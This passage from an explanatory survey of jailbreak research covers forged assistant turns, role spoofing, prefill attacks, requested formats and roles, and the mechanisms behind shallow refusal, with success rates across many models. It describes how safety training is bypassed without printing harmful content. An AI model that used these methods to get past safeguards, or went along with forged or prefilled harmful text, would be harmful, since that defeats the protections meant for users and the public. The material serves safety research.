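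That comparison is also flawed, because the follow-up in this version of the attack is meant to build on a complete answer, which a bare agreement doesn't provide. Some of the failures may have been confused or irrelevant replies, since the judge gives a 5 only to a reply that is both harmful and relevant to the request. Still, the result fits the sharp fall that Meng and colleagues saw between the two Llama versions. Agreement without content seems to be a weak and unreliable form of priming in newer models, perhaps because developers train against it.

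An outline worked nearly as well as a complete answer when it followed a reworded request. The outline result is more worrying because an attacker who forges a complete harmful answer must already have harmful information, even if only from a weaker model, and the target just adds to it. With an outline, the target supplies most of the substance. Miao and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's replies with the forged answers and found limited overlap in wording. They caution that paraphrasing could also explain the limited overlap, so it doesn't show that the replies contained new information.

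#### Rewording and tone

Miao and colleagues conclude that the forged answer is the main reason for the attack's success. They point out that a complete forged answer after the original, openly harmful request had a success rate of 57.2%, compared with 48.5% for the reworded request alone. But the outlines had a success rate of only 29.9% after the original request, which is lower than that of the reworded request alone.

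The results also vary widely between models, which the averages don't show. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, the original request with a complete forged answer succeeded 79% of the time, and the reworded request alone succeeded 36% of the time. On GPT-4.1, the rates were 20% and 51%. The general conclusion is too strong because forging was more effective than rewording on Gemini 2.0 Flash but less effective on GPT-4.1.

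Rewording the request also changes the forged answer, because the weaker model writes that answer in response to the request. Miao and colleagues examined this by leaving the first request out of the conversation and keeping only the forged answer and the follow-up. Attacks using answers to the reworded requests succeeded 75.6% of the time, compared with 60.6% for answers to the original requests. An automated moderation tool also rated the answers to the reworded requests as less toxic. A milder forged answer therefore seems to prime the model more effectively than an openly harmful one, although the two sets of answers could differ in other ways.

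The 75.6% is also only three points below the result for the full dialogue. The forged answer and the follow-up were evidently enough for the target to infer what the attacker wanted, much as the film club assistant could complete its summary without another mention of the culprit. The first request seems to matter mainly because it shapes the text that follows.

Response Attack also succeeded more often than many-shot jailbreaking in the same study, even though the many-shot attack gave most models 128 forged exchanges. This fits the idea that a forged answer works better when it concerns the request itself. But many-shot jailbreaking had been public since April 2024, so developers had had time to defend against it, which could also explain the difference.

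### Do the role labels matter?

Forged answers work almost as well when the user openly presents them as part of a message. Miao and colleagues tested this by putting the whole dialogue into one user message, either with plain-text speaker names or with only line breaks separating the three pieces. Both versions succeeded about 75% of the time, compared with 78.7% for the properly formatted conversation. This suggests that the attack doesn't depend mainly on the model accepting the forged answers as its own.

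The effect of the change varied by model. On Llama-3-8B, success fell from 69% to 58.5% with speaker names and 56% without them. On QwQ-32B, it rose slightly, from 82% to 85% with names and 86% without. On average, the official assistant label contributed little. Most of the effect came from the text itself, which an attacker can paste into an ordinary chat window, so a service would not stop this version of the attack by refusing histories supplied by its customers.

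Anil and colleagues found something similar in 2024. They swapped the user and assistant labels in their forged exchanges, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". This changed how likely a harmful answer was at a given number of examples, but had little effect on how fast the probability grew as they added examples. The changes seemed to make the attack more effective.

Labels may matter so little because authorship is irrelevant, and the model simply continues from the text's topic, tone and unfinished task. Or the model may still treat the pasted answer as an assistant's answer because it reads like one. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* supports the second explanation. It used a simple classifier to infer from a model's internal activations which role the model assigned to each token. In a short conversation about gardening, the model's written-out reasoning scored 85% as reasoning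 with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user markers.

That experiment used a 20-billion-parameter open model, but confusion about roles also affects much newer systems. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) studied text in a tool's output that poses as a message from the user. In their simplest test environment, models carried out the task planted in that text more than 95% of the time, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did so 72.5% of the time. They tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5.

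Edelman and colleagues tested what misleads the models by asking them whether a snippet of a conversation came from a tool. Some conversations contained text in the style of another role, and others contained random web text surrounded by imitation markers. Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely wrong about text in a misleading style but failed with imitation markers, while GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading style. Training a Qwen model to resist one kind of deception gave it little or no protection against the other.

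In principle, a model could avoid these mistakes by finding the last genuine marker and reading the role after it, since genuine markers are special tokens that ordinary text can't contain. This would help with a dialogue pasted into a user message, but not with a forged turn sent through a programming interface, because the service puts genuine assistant markers around that turn. Even a model that read every marker correctly would treat the forged answer as its own unless it could distinguish it from its own writing.

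### Can models recognise text they did not write?

Post-trained models, meaning models that have had chat and safety training, do process their own writing differently from other text. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this with entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ p_v log p_v

Here p_v is the model's probability that the next token is v, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Entropy is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability, and higher when many tokens are plausible. G. and Lindsey had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts and then read one another's answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The difference was close to zero in models with about two billion parameters and largest at around 70 billion. Llama-3.1-70B showed no such difference before its chat training.

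This could in principle help a model notice a forged turn, but a difference in entropy doesn't mean the model can report it. G. and Lindsey tested that separately with Llama-3.1-70B. They asked it, for example, to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and fixed the first words of its reply so that it had to write about haggis. They then asked whether someone else had supplied the opening. Short openings reliably triggered detection on five of the eight subjects, and on those five the model gave the correct answer a probability between 56% and 99%.

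The model seems to determine whether an opening was planted by comparing the reply with what it was going to write. When the researchers replaced its stored representation of the open question with one from a question specifically about haggis, the probability that it reported a planted opening fell below 1% for four of the subjects and to 16% for the fifth. The signal behind the entropy difference played no part in that decision. A forged answer that fits the user's question would presumably be much harder for the model to detect than an unexpected paragraph about haggis.

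Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested forged earlier turns directly in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They began with harmless choices, such as between independent games and blockbusters, and kept only the questions that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. They then forged an earlier turn in which the model had chosen the other option, and asked for its final answer. They also planted text in the model's reasoning and at the start of its current reply.

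When researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether someone else had written any of its earlier text, it identified between 9% and 35% of the planted passages that contradicted its preferences, depending on where they were. The detection rate for forged earlier turns appears to be at the low end of this range. The model never attributed its own text to someone else in this test. Detection rose considerably, up to 95% for planted reasoning, when the researchers asked more detailed questions and allowed the model to reason, so the lower figures partly reflect how they asked.

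Recognising a forgery and resisting it were almost uncorrelated (0.08) across all the models and types of planted text. With forged earlier turns, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference without recognising the forgery in 28% of cases, and in 4% it recognised the forgery but went along with it. Resistance depended mostly on whether the planted answer contradicted the model's preference, while recognition depended more on style.

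Wang and colleagues ran a larger test with 2,772 items based on ordinary conversations, in which they replaced some of the assistant's turns with text from other sources. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the 14 models. Given one original turn and one replacement, it would rate the replacement as more suspicious about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But when the models were only asked to continue the conversations, they almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did. An attacker has no reason to ask the model whether its history is genuine, so the unprompted result is closer to a real attack.

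Some of the apparent recognition also comes from superficial clues. In one set of transcripts, the test software had left hidden formatting tags in messages from GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence that it hadn't written the messages, and removing the tags changed its answers substantially. On a set of programming tasks, some models were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost everything in that set, including most of its own successful work.

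Openly bad behaviour is another clue that earlier turns are forged. When the planted turns showed an assistant taking seriously misaligned actions, Claude Opus 4.5 said in 88% of cases that it had not written them. Wang and colleagues had no genuine examples of such behaviour from the model to compare with, so the model may deny writing anything that looks bad. Either way, a forgery that shows openly bad behaviour is probably easier to reject than a milder one. This may partly explain why Miao and colleagues had more success with milder forged answers, but they didn't ask their target models who had written the text, and Wang and colleagues didn't measure how often a forged history led to a successful jailbreak.

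## What does asking for a particular opening or format do?

An attacker can try to shape the model's next answer instead of forging earlier ones. The attacker can fix its first words with a prefill, or use a requested framing, which is only a request for particular first words, a table, an outline, a story or a role.

### Fixing the first words

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, define a prefill in terms of the reply's tokens. Let x be everything the model M reads before it replies. Normally the model draws its first token from its own probabilities:

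y_1 ~ P_M(· | x)

The sign ~ means "drawn from", and the dot stands for any token in the vocabulary. In a prefill, the caller supplies the first k tokens, written ŷ_1 to ŷ_k, and the first token that the model chooses is the next one:

y_{k+1} ~ P_M(· | x, ŷ_1, …, ŷ_k)

The request and the model's parameters stay the same. But safety training mostly makes a refusal likely directly after a harmful request, and the prefill has already filled that position with something else. (What changes inside the model is a separate question, which *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studies in small open models.)

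Suppose someone at the film club has access to the developer's interface and uses a prefill to start the assistant's reply with "The person who sank the boat was". The assistant can no longer open with a polite refusal, and the most natural next words are "the daughter". It could still write "someone you'll meet at the screening", so refusing is awkward but still possible. A member with an ordinary chat window can only ask the assistant to begin with those seven words, and the assistant can instead start by saying that it doesn't reveal endings.

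### Why asking is usually weaker

The difference is easy to see if we split the probability of success into two parts. Let C mean that the model complies with the harmful request, and A that it adopts the requested opening. Then:

P(C) = P(A) × P(C | A) + P(not A) × P(C | not A)

Suppose a model adopts the requested opening 30% of the time, complies in 80% of those cases, and refuses whenever it doesn't adopt the opening. Asking for the opening then succeeds 24% of the time. A prefill supplies the opening every time, so it would succeed 80% of the time. The comparison isn't exact, because asking for an opening adds an instruction to the user's message, which may itself affect whether the model refuses.

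*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), an audit of the subjects that models decline to discuss, tested the same sentence in different places when questioning DeepSeek-R1. The sentence uncovered more refused subjects when it was placed at the start of the model's written-out reasoning than at the end of the user's message. This fits the argument, although the user-message version wasn't a pure request, because it also fixed a list number at the start of the reply.

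### Helpfulness against safety

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) offered an early explanation of why asking for a particular opening works, which they called "competing objectives". Chat models are trained to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals rarely conflict in ordinary use, but a requested opening can make them conflict. The instruction to begin with certain words looks harmless, and training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions. Once the model has written an eager opening, a refusal would be a very unusual continuation in the text it originally learned from.

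They tested the idea on 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests, and read all the answers themselves. GPT-4 complied with one request when they asked directly, two when they asked it to start with a neutral greeting, and seven when they asked for an enthusiastic opening. Claude v1.3 complied with none in any condition. The theory predicts the increase for GPT-4, but the difference between two and seven is small and could be chance.

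A related experiment gives stronger support. The instructions ruled out phrases that refusals usually contain, without asking for any particular opening. GPT-4 complied with eight requests and Claude v1.3 with five. When Wei and colleagues reversed the instructions to encourage apologies and caveats, neither model complied with any requests, so a list of style rules was not enough by itself to make them comply.

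Wei and colleagues argue that larger models won't solve the problem, because the conflict lies in what the training rewards. That seems right but incomplete, since developers can change the balance between the goals. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack in their tests, probably because Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. However, it also refused a harmless control question in the same role-play, and it remained vulnerable to other attacks.

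### Formats and styles

A request for a list or a table doesn't obviously rule out a refusal, so competing objectives may not fully explain the effect of asking for a format. Wei and colleagues also describe "mismatched generalization", where a model can do things its safety training never covered. A model may be able to write in an unusual format but have been trained on few refusals of requests for that format. This fits Lu and colleagues' account of how refusal spreads.

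Even ordinary formats, such as lists, seem to help attacks succeed. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) took 2,134 harmful requests from seven public test sets and removed the words that specified a style, such as "create a list of", leaving only the harmful subject. The original requests succeeded more often than the shortened ones on 32 of the 36 models tested.

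One problem is that removing the wording can also remove the request. Given a bare noun phrase with no instruction, a model may reply with a definition or a question, which the judge would count as a failed attack. Xiao and colleagues report that the effect also appeared in a controlled test with invented style wording, which makes this objection less serious.

Their training experiment gives more evidence about the cause. They trained Llama-3.1-8B further on 1,000 harmless instructions, in versions that asked for lists, poems or no particular style. Training on lists made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests for lists, and training on poems did the same for poems. Whether the style wording came at the start or the end of the instruction made little difference. Adding a few safety examples in the matching style prevented most of the increase in compliance.

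This looks more like mismatched generalisation than competing objectives. If the harmless examples teach a model to give lists when users ask for them, it will do the same for harmful requests that look similar, and examples of refusals in the same style can correct this. A conflict between obedience and safety should be harder to remove with a few examples. Both explanations may be true, with competing objectives mattering more for openings that imply agreement and mismatched generalisation mattering more for formats.

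### Roles

A requested framing can make a model much more likely to give harmful answers, even in a single turn. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tested 1,100 pairs of a role and a question, using system instructions to assign the model a character likely to comply. Three open models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time with the role, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% with the question alone.

Two details make this increase less alarming. The roles were set in the system instructions, which users of a normal chat service can't edit. Some questions also had acceptable answers. For example, a model could answer a question about how to disrupt businesses that harm the environment by suggesting a boycott or, in the role of an extremist, sabotage. Part of the increase therefore came from the role changing what counted as a fitting answer, rather than from the model refusing less often.

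The paper also found a direction in the models' internal activations that separates their default assistant character from other characters. Pushing the activations towards the assistant end significantly reduced harmful answers. In most cases the model gave a harmless answer instead of refusing, which again suggests that the role determined what the model said as well as whether it answered.

### How a framing gains force over several turns

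When a single message contains both the requested format and the harmful subject, the subject gives the model a reason to reject both. Over several turns, the user can ask for the format while the subject is still harmless, so the model has nothing to refuse and P(A) is close to 1. The formatted answer is then part of the conversation history, and the user can later ask for the next entry without mentioning the format.

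Response priming requires models to continue a pattern once they have started it, and there is good evidence that they do. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied models that repeatedly receive an observation and reply with an action, for example to find a way through a maze. The researchers measured attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. When writing a new reply, the models gave unusually high weight to tokens at about the same position in their earlier replies. The total weight on earlier replies grew as the conversation got longer, while the weight on the user's messages stayed about the same.

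This copying hurt performance. When Wan and colleagues periodically cleared most of the history, Qwen3-8B's average score over eight tasks rose from 54.4 to 68.9. High attention weights don't prove that a model is copying, though. The effect is also probably weaker in ordinary chat, because these tasks call for very uniform replies.

Models can also become less reliable at following a requested format as a conversation goes on. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves et al., 2026) gave 11 models a formatting or style instruction at the first turn and then asked 50 questions in a row. When there was only one instruction, average accuracy in following it fell by 26% between the first and the last turn. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost up to 12%. If the user replaced the instruction with a new one, accuracy returned to about its original level, then fell faster than before.

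These results are compatible if the model's own replies matter more than the old instruction. Each reply becomes part of the history, so keeping the format would make the model more likely to keep it again, and a slip would make further slips more likely. Canaverde and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They also excluded instructions that models tend to satisfy without being told, so the models always had to depart from their usual habits. A model may keep using a table or outline that suits the subject for longer than it would keep avoiding pronouns. Most attacks also need far fewer than 50 turns.

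Another experiment in *The Assistant Axis* comes closest to directly testing this with harmful requests. The first turn gave the model one of 275 roles and asked it an unrelated question. The second turn asked one of 440 harmful questions. The further the first answer was from the default assistant character, the more often the second answer was harmful, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52. The particular role also mattered, since an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers.

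However, the instruction to play the role was still in the input at the second turn, so the correlation could come from the instruction, the model's answer in character, or both. Replacing the first answer with a neutral one while keeping the instruction would separate the two. The same paper found that, in longer conversations, the user's latest message predicted quite well how far the model was from its default character, but poorly predicted the change from its previous position. So a role adopted early lasts only if the user's later messages keep supporting it.

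### Early results with prefills

Prefills don't depend on the model choosing to adopt the framing. *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks* tested them on four early open models, using 485 harmful requests. It compared short openings that agreed and restated the task with longer ones that began the answer. Another language model without safety training wrote the longer openings.

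Without a prefill, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 produced no harmful answers. It produced them 23% of the time with the short opening and 51% with the longer one. On the two Vicuna models, both openings succeeded about 85% of the time. The researchers suggest that a model has difficulty switching to a refusal once its reply has started to comply. The Llama-2 results support this, since the opening that went further toward complying worked better.

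The rates depend heavily on the judge. For the smaller Llama-2 model, an automated judge counted 66% of the answers to the longer openings as harmful, while one of the researchers read them and counted 91%. The automated judge seemed to miss harmful answers that contained an apology. The human judge counted an answer as harmful even if the model refused to continue after giving some harmful content. Neither judge assessed the quality of the answers, and the paper notes that some successful attacks produced only vague or incorrect information.

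### The 2026 study of open-weight models

Struppek and colleagues at the research institute FAR.AI tested prefills on 50 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from six providers. They used 23 kinds of opening, including plain agreement, imitations of other sorts of document, and deliberately garbled text. Each kind had five variants for every request, so an attacker could make 115 attempts per request. The main test set contained 179 plainly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

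In the study, two automated judges read each answer without seeing the prefill, so its wording couldn't make an answer look harmful. The main results count an answer as a success only if both judges rated it as giving strong help. The researchers also sent each request 115 times without a prefill, so extra attempts alone can't explain the difference.

The paper highlights six large recent models. With five attempts using the most successful single kind of opening, the attack success rate was 74% for GLM-4.7 and above 90% for four others. With all 115 attempts, it approached 100% for nearly all the models. Qwen3-Next Thinking was the most resistant, at about 32% for the best single kind of opening and 75% for all kinds combined.

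Prefilling explains only part of some of these figures. DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers to 83% of the requests in 115 attempts with no prefill, and most of the Llama 3 and 4 models also readily gave harmful answers when requests were repeated. The effect of prefilling is clearest on models such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which refused most direct requests but had an attack success rate above 90% with the most effective kind of opening.

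Plain agreement did badly, succeeding on average with about 20% of requests, or 47% if the opening also named the subject. The three most successful kinds averaged between 67% and 74%, and garbled text was among the least successful. Forged agreement in earlier turns was similarly weak.

Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family, although the larger Llama-2 model in the 2023 tests was somewhat more resistant than the smaller one. Wei and colleagues had predicted that size alone wouldn't help.

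### What happens with reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out its thoughts before its final answer, so a caller can fix the start of either part. Reasoning can give the model a chance to recover from a fixed opening, but Struppek and colleagues found that it often recovered too late. When they fixed the start of the reasoning, most of these models wrote the harmful content there, in an organised form, and then refused in the final answer.

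The study counts this as a success, which is reasonable for a model running on the attacker's own computer, where the attacker can read everything. Counting it as one would overstate the danger on a service that hides the reasoning from users.

One model did much better, complying with only 25% of requests across all the attempts. It typically explained in its reasoning why the request was unacceptable and then refused. But when the researchers bypassed the reasoning, the success rate rose to at least 99%. Openings tailored to a particular model also overcame some of the resistance. One such opening succeeded with 55% of requests on Qwen3-Next Thinking.

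Bypassing the reasoning has a drawback for the attacker, because it can make the model less accurate. On a set of mathematics problems that the model normally solved 96% of the time, most openings reduced its accuracy by between 10 and 54 percentage points. The harmful requests in the study mainly asked for general information and needed little reasoning, so the success rates may not apply to technically difficult tasks. The researchers also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct.

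Another reason not to treat prefills as the decisive weakness of open models is that anyone who can run such a model can also edit its parameters to remove most refusals, and edited versions are publicly available. Struppek and colleagues compared three of these with prefilled originals and found roughly similar success rates. Another model judged the prefilled answers better for one of the three and the edited model's answers better for the other two. The main advantage of prefilling is convenience, because it needs no change to the model.

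### Why developers don't simply ban them

Prefills have many ordinary uses. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response*, an older guide for developers, recommends starting the reply with a single curly bracket so that Claude skips the friendly introduction and returns data in a form another program can read. It also suggests a prefill for long role-plays. In its example, a user has been chatting with Claude as Sherlock Holmes for 50 turns and asks about a muddy shoe. Without a prefill, Claude begins its answer "As an AI assistant". When the reply is prefilled with the character's name, Claude answers as Holmes. This is an illustration, not an experiment, but in it a requested style fades, as Canaverde and colleagues measured, and a prefill restores it.

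Anthropic's current guide, *Prompting best practices*, lists further uses for prefilling, including continuing an interrupted answer and getting around unnecessary refusals. The last use is hard to separate from misuse, because a developer whose model wrongly refuses a harmless medical question and an attacker with a harmful one may both start the answer with words that make refusal less natural. Anthropic's newer models no longer accept prefills, and the company now considers clear instructions sufficient for most of these purposes. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* offers prefilling as a beta feature.

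Safety researchers also use this technique. In *AuditBench* (2026), a set of models with hidden behaviours, used to test methods for detecting them, an automated investigator can write the start of a model's reply. The audit of forbidden topics used the same technique.

Banning requests for formats would be even less practical, since tables, outlines and stories are a large part of what people want from a chat model. But a service can enforce a format without ruling out refusal. With OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a developer specifies the fields that an answer must contain. According to *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, the model can still refuse an unsafe request, and the service returns the refusal in a separate field that the developer's program can detect. A prefill has no such field, so the model has to put any refusal after words that somebody else has written.

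## Why does the model not refuse?

A model that declines a direct request may answer the same request after a prefill or a few turns of conversation. Researchers have proposed four main explanations:

- Safety training may change only the first few words of a reply.
- The model's tendency to continue the existing text may outweigh a signal of harm that is still present inside it.
- A long conversation may alter how the model represents the request, or how much attention the request gets.
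- Safety training may include too few harmful requests that arise in the middle of a conversation.

More than one of these explanations can be true. The best evidence is about prefills, because a researcher can set the opening of a reply and keep everything else the same.

### Shallow refusal

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of a reply's first few tokens. They noticed that chat models tend to begin refusals with the same few phrases. On 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with one of two stock phrases 96.1% of the time, and Gemma-7B used a single phrase 96.7% of the time.

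They then started each reply from the base versions of these models, which have had no chat or safety training, with a refusal phrase of this kind. The Llama base model normally gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. With a refusing opening, this fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For the Gemma base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. A base model can therefore already continue a refusal once the refusal has started, and safety training could achieve most of its effect by making the opening likely.

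To find out whether training had in fact taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model, one token at a time:

D_k = Σ_v π_chat(v | x, y_{<k}) log [ π_chat(v | x, y_{<k}) / π_base(v | x, y_{<k}) ]

Here x is a harmful request, y is a harmful answer written by another model, and the sum covers every token v in the vocabulary. D_k is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities to the k-th token, and grows as those probabilities diverge. For both Llama and Gemma, D_k was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have.

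The probability of a whole harmful answer shows why this matters:

P(y | x) = P(y_1 | x) × P(y_2, …, y_n | x, y_1)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that training lowers the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9. The model then gives this answer less than once in a thousand attempts and looks safe. A prefill supplies y_1, so only the second factor remains and the probability rises to 0.9.

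Llama-2-7B-Chat behaved roughly this way, with its rate of harmful answers rising from almost zero to 42.1% with five prefilled tokens, 51.5% with ten and 57.0% with forty. Most of the increase therefore came from the first five. When Qi and colleagues also trained the model on examples in which a refusal interrupts a harmful answer, the rate with five prefilled tokens fell to 2.8%. This result is stronger evidence than the comparison of probabilities because changing the supposed cause also changed the effect. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result for a training method that suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. The method made models more resistant to prefills, but it also strengthened suppression at the opening.

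### How small chances add up

A model can still turn to refusal after a harmful opening. Suppose that each later token has the same small chance h of starting a refusal. The chance that this happens somewhere in the next n tokens is:

P(refusal within n tokens) = 1 − (1 − h)^n

For 100 tokens, this is 9.5% if h is 0.001 and 63% if h is 0.01. These values of h are invented, but they show that a change too small to notice at any single token can determine whether a model usually recovers.

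The formula assumes that h stays constant, which is unlikely. If h is 0.01 for the first 20 tokens and zero afterwards, the total chance is only 18%. Timing also matters, since a refusal at the 90th token comes after the model has written most of the harmful text.

### Why training stops at the opening

Qi and colleagues give two reasons why ordinary training would be shallow. First, people who write example answers have no reason to write a harmful answer that turns into a refusal halfway. Second, in reinforcement learning, a model receives rewards for answers it generates itself, so a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful openings it would need to learn to recover from.

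*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a third reason, which would apply even to perfectly written refusals. Training changes a model most where its predictions were poor. If the model gives the desired token a probability p, the gradient of the loss −log p with respect to that token's score is p − 1. For the first word of a refusal, p might be 0.01, which gives a gradient of −0.99 and a large correction. Near the end, p might be 0.99, which gives a gradient of only −0.01. The base model can already predict the rest of a refusal from its opening, so training changes little after the opening. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes shallow refusal to a training signal that fades at later tokens.

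Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this, but their proof assumes that later tokens are almost certain. Their measurements on two Llama base models support a weaker assumption. The probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, both in refusals and in harmful answers, and they argue that about 0.5 is already high for ordinary language. But at 0.5 the gradient is still half its maximum, so the argument explains why training changes the opening most, but not why it would leave later tokens nearly unchanged.

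The same researchers found that a model can start by refusing and still give a harmful answer. They cut off a genuine refusal at a random point, inserted a short piece of a harmful answer and let the model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B went on to give harmful answers more than 75% of the time. In the film club, this would be like letting the assistant write two polite sentences about not revealing endings, then inserting "The person who sank the boat was". These replies began the way models are trained to refuse, so the first few tokens can't be the whole explanation.

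*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate safety, points out that the evidence for shallow refusal comes from selected models and doesn't establish that safety training changes only a model's style. The effects of training also don't have to be concentrated in the first few tokens. When *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to write an assessment of the conversation before deciding how to answer, the effects were spread across the assessment.

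### A harm signal that stays intact

A model might answer a harmful request because nothing inside it marks the request as harmful. Researchers can test this by examining the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. If these differ consistently between harmful and harmless requests, a simple classifier called a probe can learn to tell the two apart. The pattern that separates them is the harm representation.

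Alex Kwon, an independent researcher, used such a probe in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, published in July 2026. The main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model that refused all 100 harmful test requests when Kwon sent them directly. With a short, agreeing prefill, it refused only three. On a scale from 0 to 1, the probe's average score was 0.975 for the harmful requests that the model now answered and 0.055 for harmless requests.

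The prefill could not have changed these harm readings, because the model computes each token's activations only from that token and the ones before it, and the prefill comes after the request. Kwon found that the readings were already strong for requests that the model went on to answer, so a failure to represent the harm can't explain the compliance.

Three other models with up to 3.8 billion parameters gave similar results. In the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium, a prefill reduced refusals from 100% to 15%. Qwen2.5-7B still refused 24% of the requests.

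The harm representation had some influence on whether the model refused. With a weaker prefill, the model refused 41 requests and answered 29. A randomly chosen refused request had a higher harm score than a randomly chosen answered one 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer, where chance would be 50%. Kwon interprets this to mean that a strong prefill overpowers the harm signal. However, the sample was only 70 requests, which also differed in topic and severity.

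A probe can also respond to alarming words rather than to harm. To test for this, Kwon compared harmful requests with and without such words. The probe gave both groups almost identical scores (0.983 and 0.982), and the model refused all of the requests. But on harmful requests from another test set, the average score was 0.49. The probe is much better at detecting harm in requests worded like its training examples than in other requests.

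### The early window

Kwon next tried to restore refusal by changing the model's activations while leaving the prefill in place. The experiment strengthened the harm representation at chosen positions within the prefill and the next 18 tokens of the reply.

| Where Kwon added the harm signal | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Whole window | 41% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
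| First position only | 9% |

The first half worked as well as the whole window, while the second half had almost no effect. This refines Qi and colleagues' account, because the outcome depends on a stretch of several tokens, not just the first. But the "first half of the response" in Kwon's description covers only the prefill and about seven more tokens, so the result is compatible with shallow refusal.

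Part of the effect was general disruption. In a related run, adding the harm signal led the model to refuse 48% of the requests, but adding an unrelated signal of the same size led it to refuse 14%. In a more complete intervention, Kwon measured the average difference between the model's activations when it refused and when it complied, and added that difference to the first half of the window. The model then refused 74% of new requests, compared with none when Kwon added a random change of the same size.

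These findings seem to conflict with those of Lyu and colleagues, who could turn a refusal into a harmful answer late in the reply. Both could be right if the important tokens are those just after the harmful text begins, wherever that is. In Kwon's experiments, the harmful text always began at the start of the reply. Neither study tested this explanation.

### Does the prefill suppress refusal?

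A prefill could work by suppressing a safety mechanism, or the model could just be continuing the text in front of it. Kwon tested this by blocking attention to the prefill. Blocking it for the first few new tokens raised refusals from 3% to 24% and cut the share of answers with harmful content from 51% to 18%. Blocking it for later tokens had almost no effect, and neither did blocking an equal amount of attention to other parts of the input.

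The most informative comparison used the base version of the same model, which has had no safety training and so has no trained refusal to suppress. Blocking the prefill in the same way reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while blocking other text left it at 64%. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, blocking the prefill reduced harmful content from 68% to 30%, compared with 66% in the control. The prefill therefore affected the base models much as it affected the chat model, and most of its effect seems to come from the model's ordinary tendency to continue the text it is given.

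Safety training mainly affected what the models did once that influence was gone. The chat model often went back to refusing, whereas the base model just produced less harmful content. When the block made compliance less likely, the share of the lost probability that shifted to refusal words was about eight times as large in the chat model as in the base model. Kwon regards this as a small effect of safety training on top of the general effect.

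This work is careful but narrow in scope. Most of the experiments on the mechanism used two models, with 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters. In the 7-billion-parameter chat model, blocking attention did not clearly restore refusals. Even in the small model, blocking attention left most of the compliance in place, so the prefill must also act in other ways. Kwon tested no frontier models, and the results concern only prefills.

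It is also unclear how localised refusal is inside a model. Nguyen and colleagues cite studies that trace refusal to 50 attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention) in Llama models, or that bypass it by changing a single neuron. Kwon disabled the attention heads in a Qwen model one at a time, and the model still refused every request. These results don't directly contradict each other, since Kwon did not test individual neurons and disabling one head is different from disabling 50.

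### Refusal can return in the middle of an answer

Evidence from a much larger model also suggests that information about harm survives a prefill. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after a harmful prefill of 100 tokens. When they inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of the harmful answer, Claude refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens.

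This result is consistent with both shallow refusal and an intact harm signal. The model could still refuse in response to the harmful content, but it did so reliably only at the kind of position where safety training had taught it to refuse.

Probes gave similar results in open models. They separated harmful from harmless answers with more than 99.5% accuracy at the inserted markers, and did consistently worse at the last ordinary token of the answer. The harmful and harmless training examples came from different collections, so the probes may have partly learned to distinguish the sources, but this is less of a concern because they also worked well on other test sets.

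### What a conversation does to the harm signal

Shallow refusal alone can't explain multi-turn attacks such as Crescendo, which leads the model towards the attacker's goal through a series of ordinary questions. The attacker doesn't dictate any part of the reply. Each reply begins right after a genuine assistant marker, where refusal training should be strongest, and the model still complies. We would also need to know why the reply doesn't open with a refusal.

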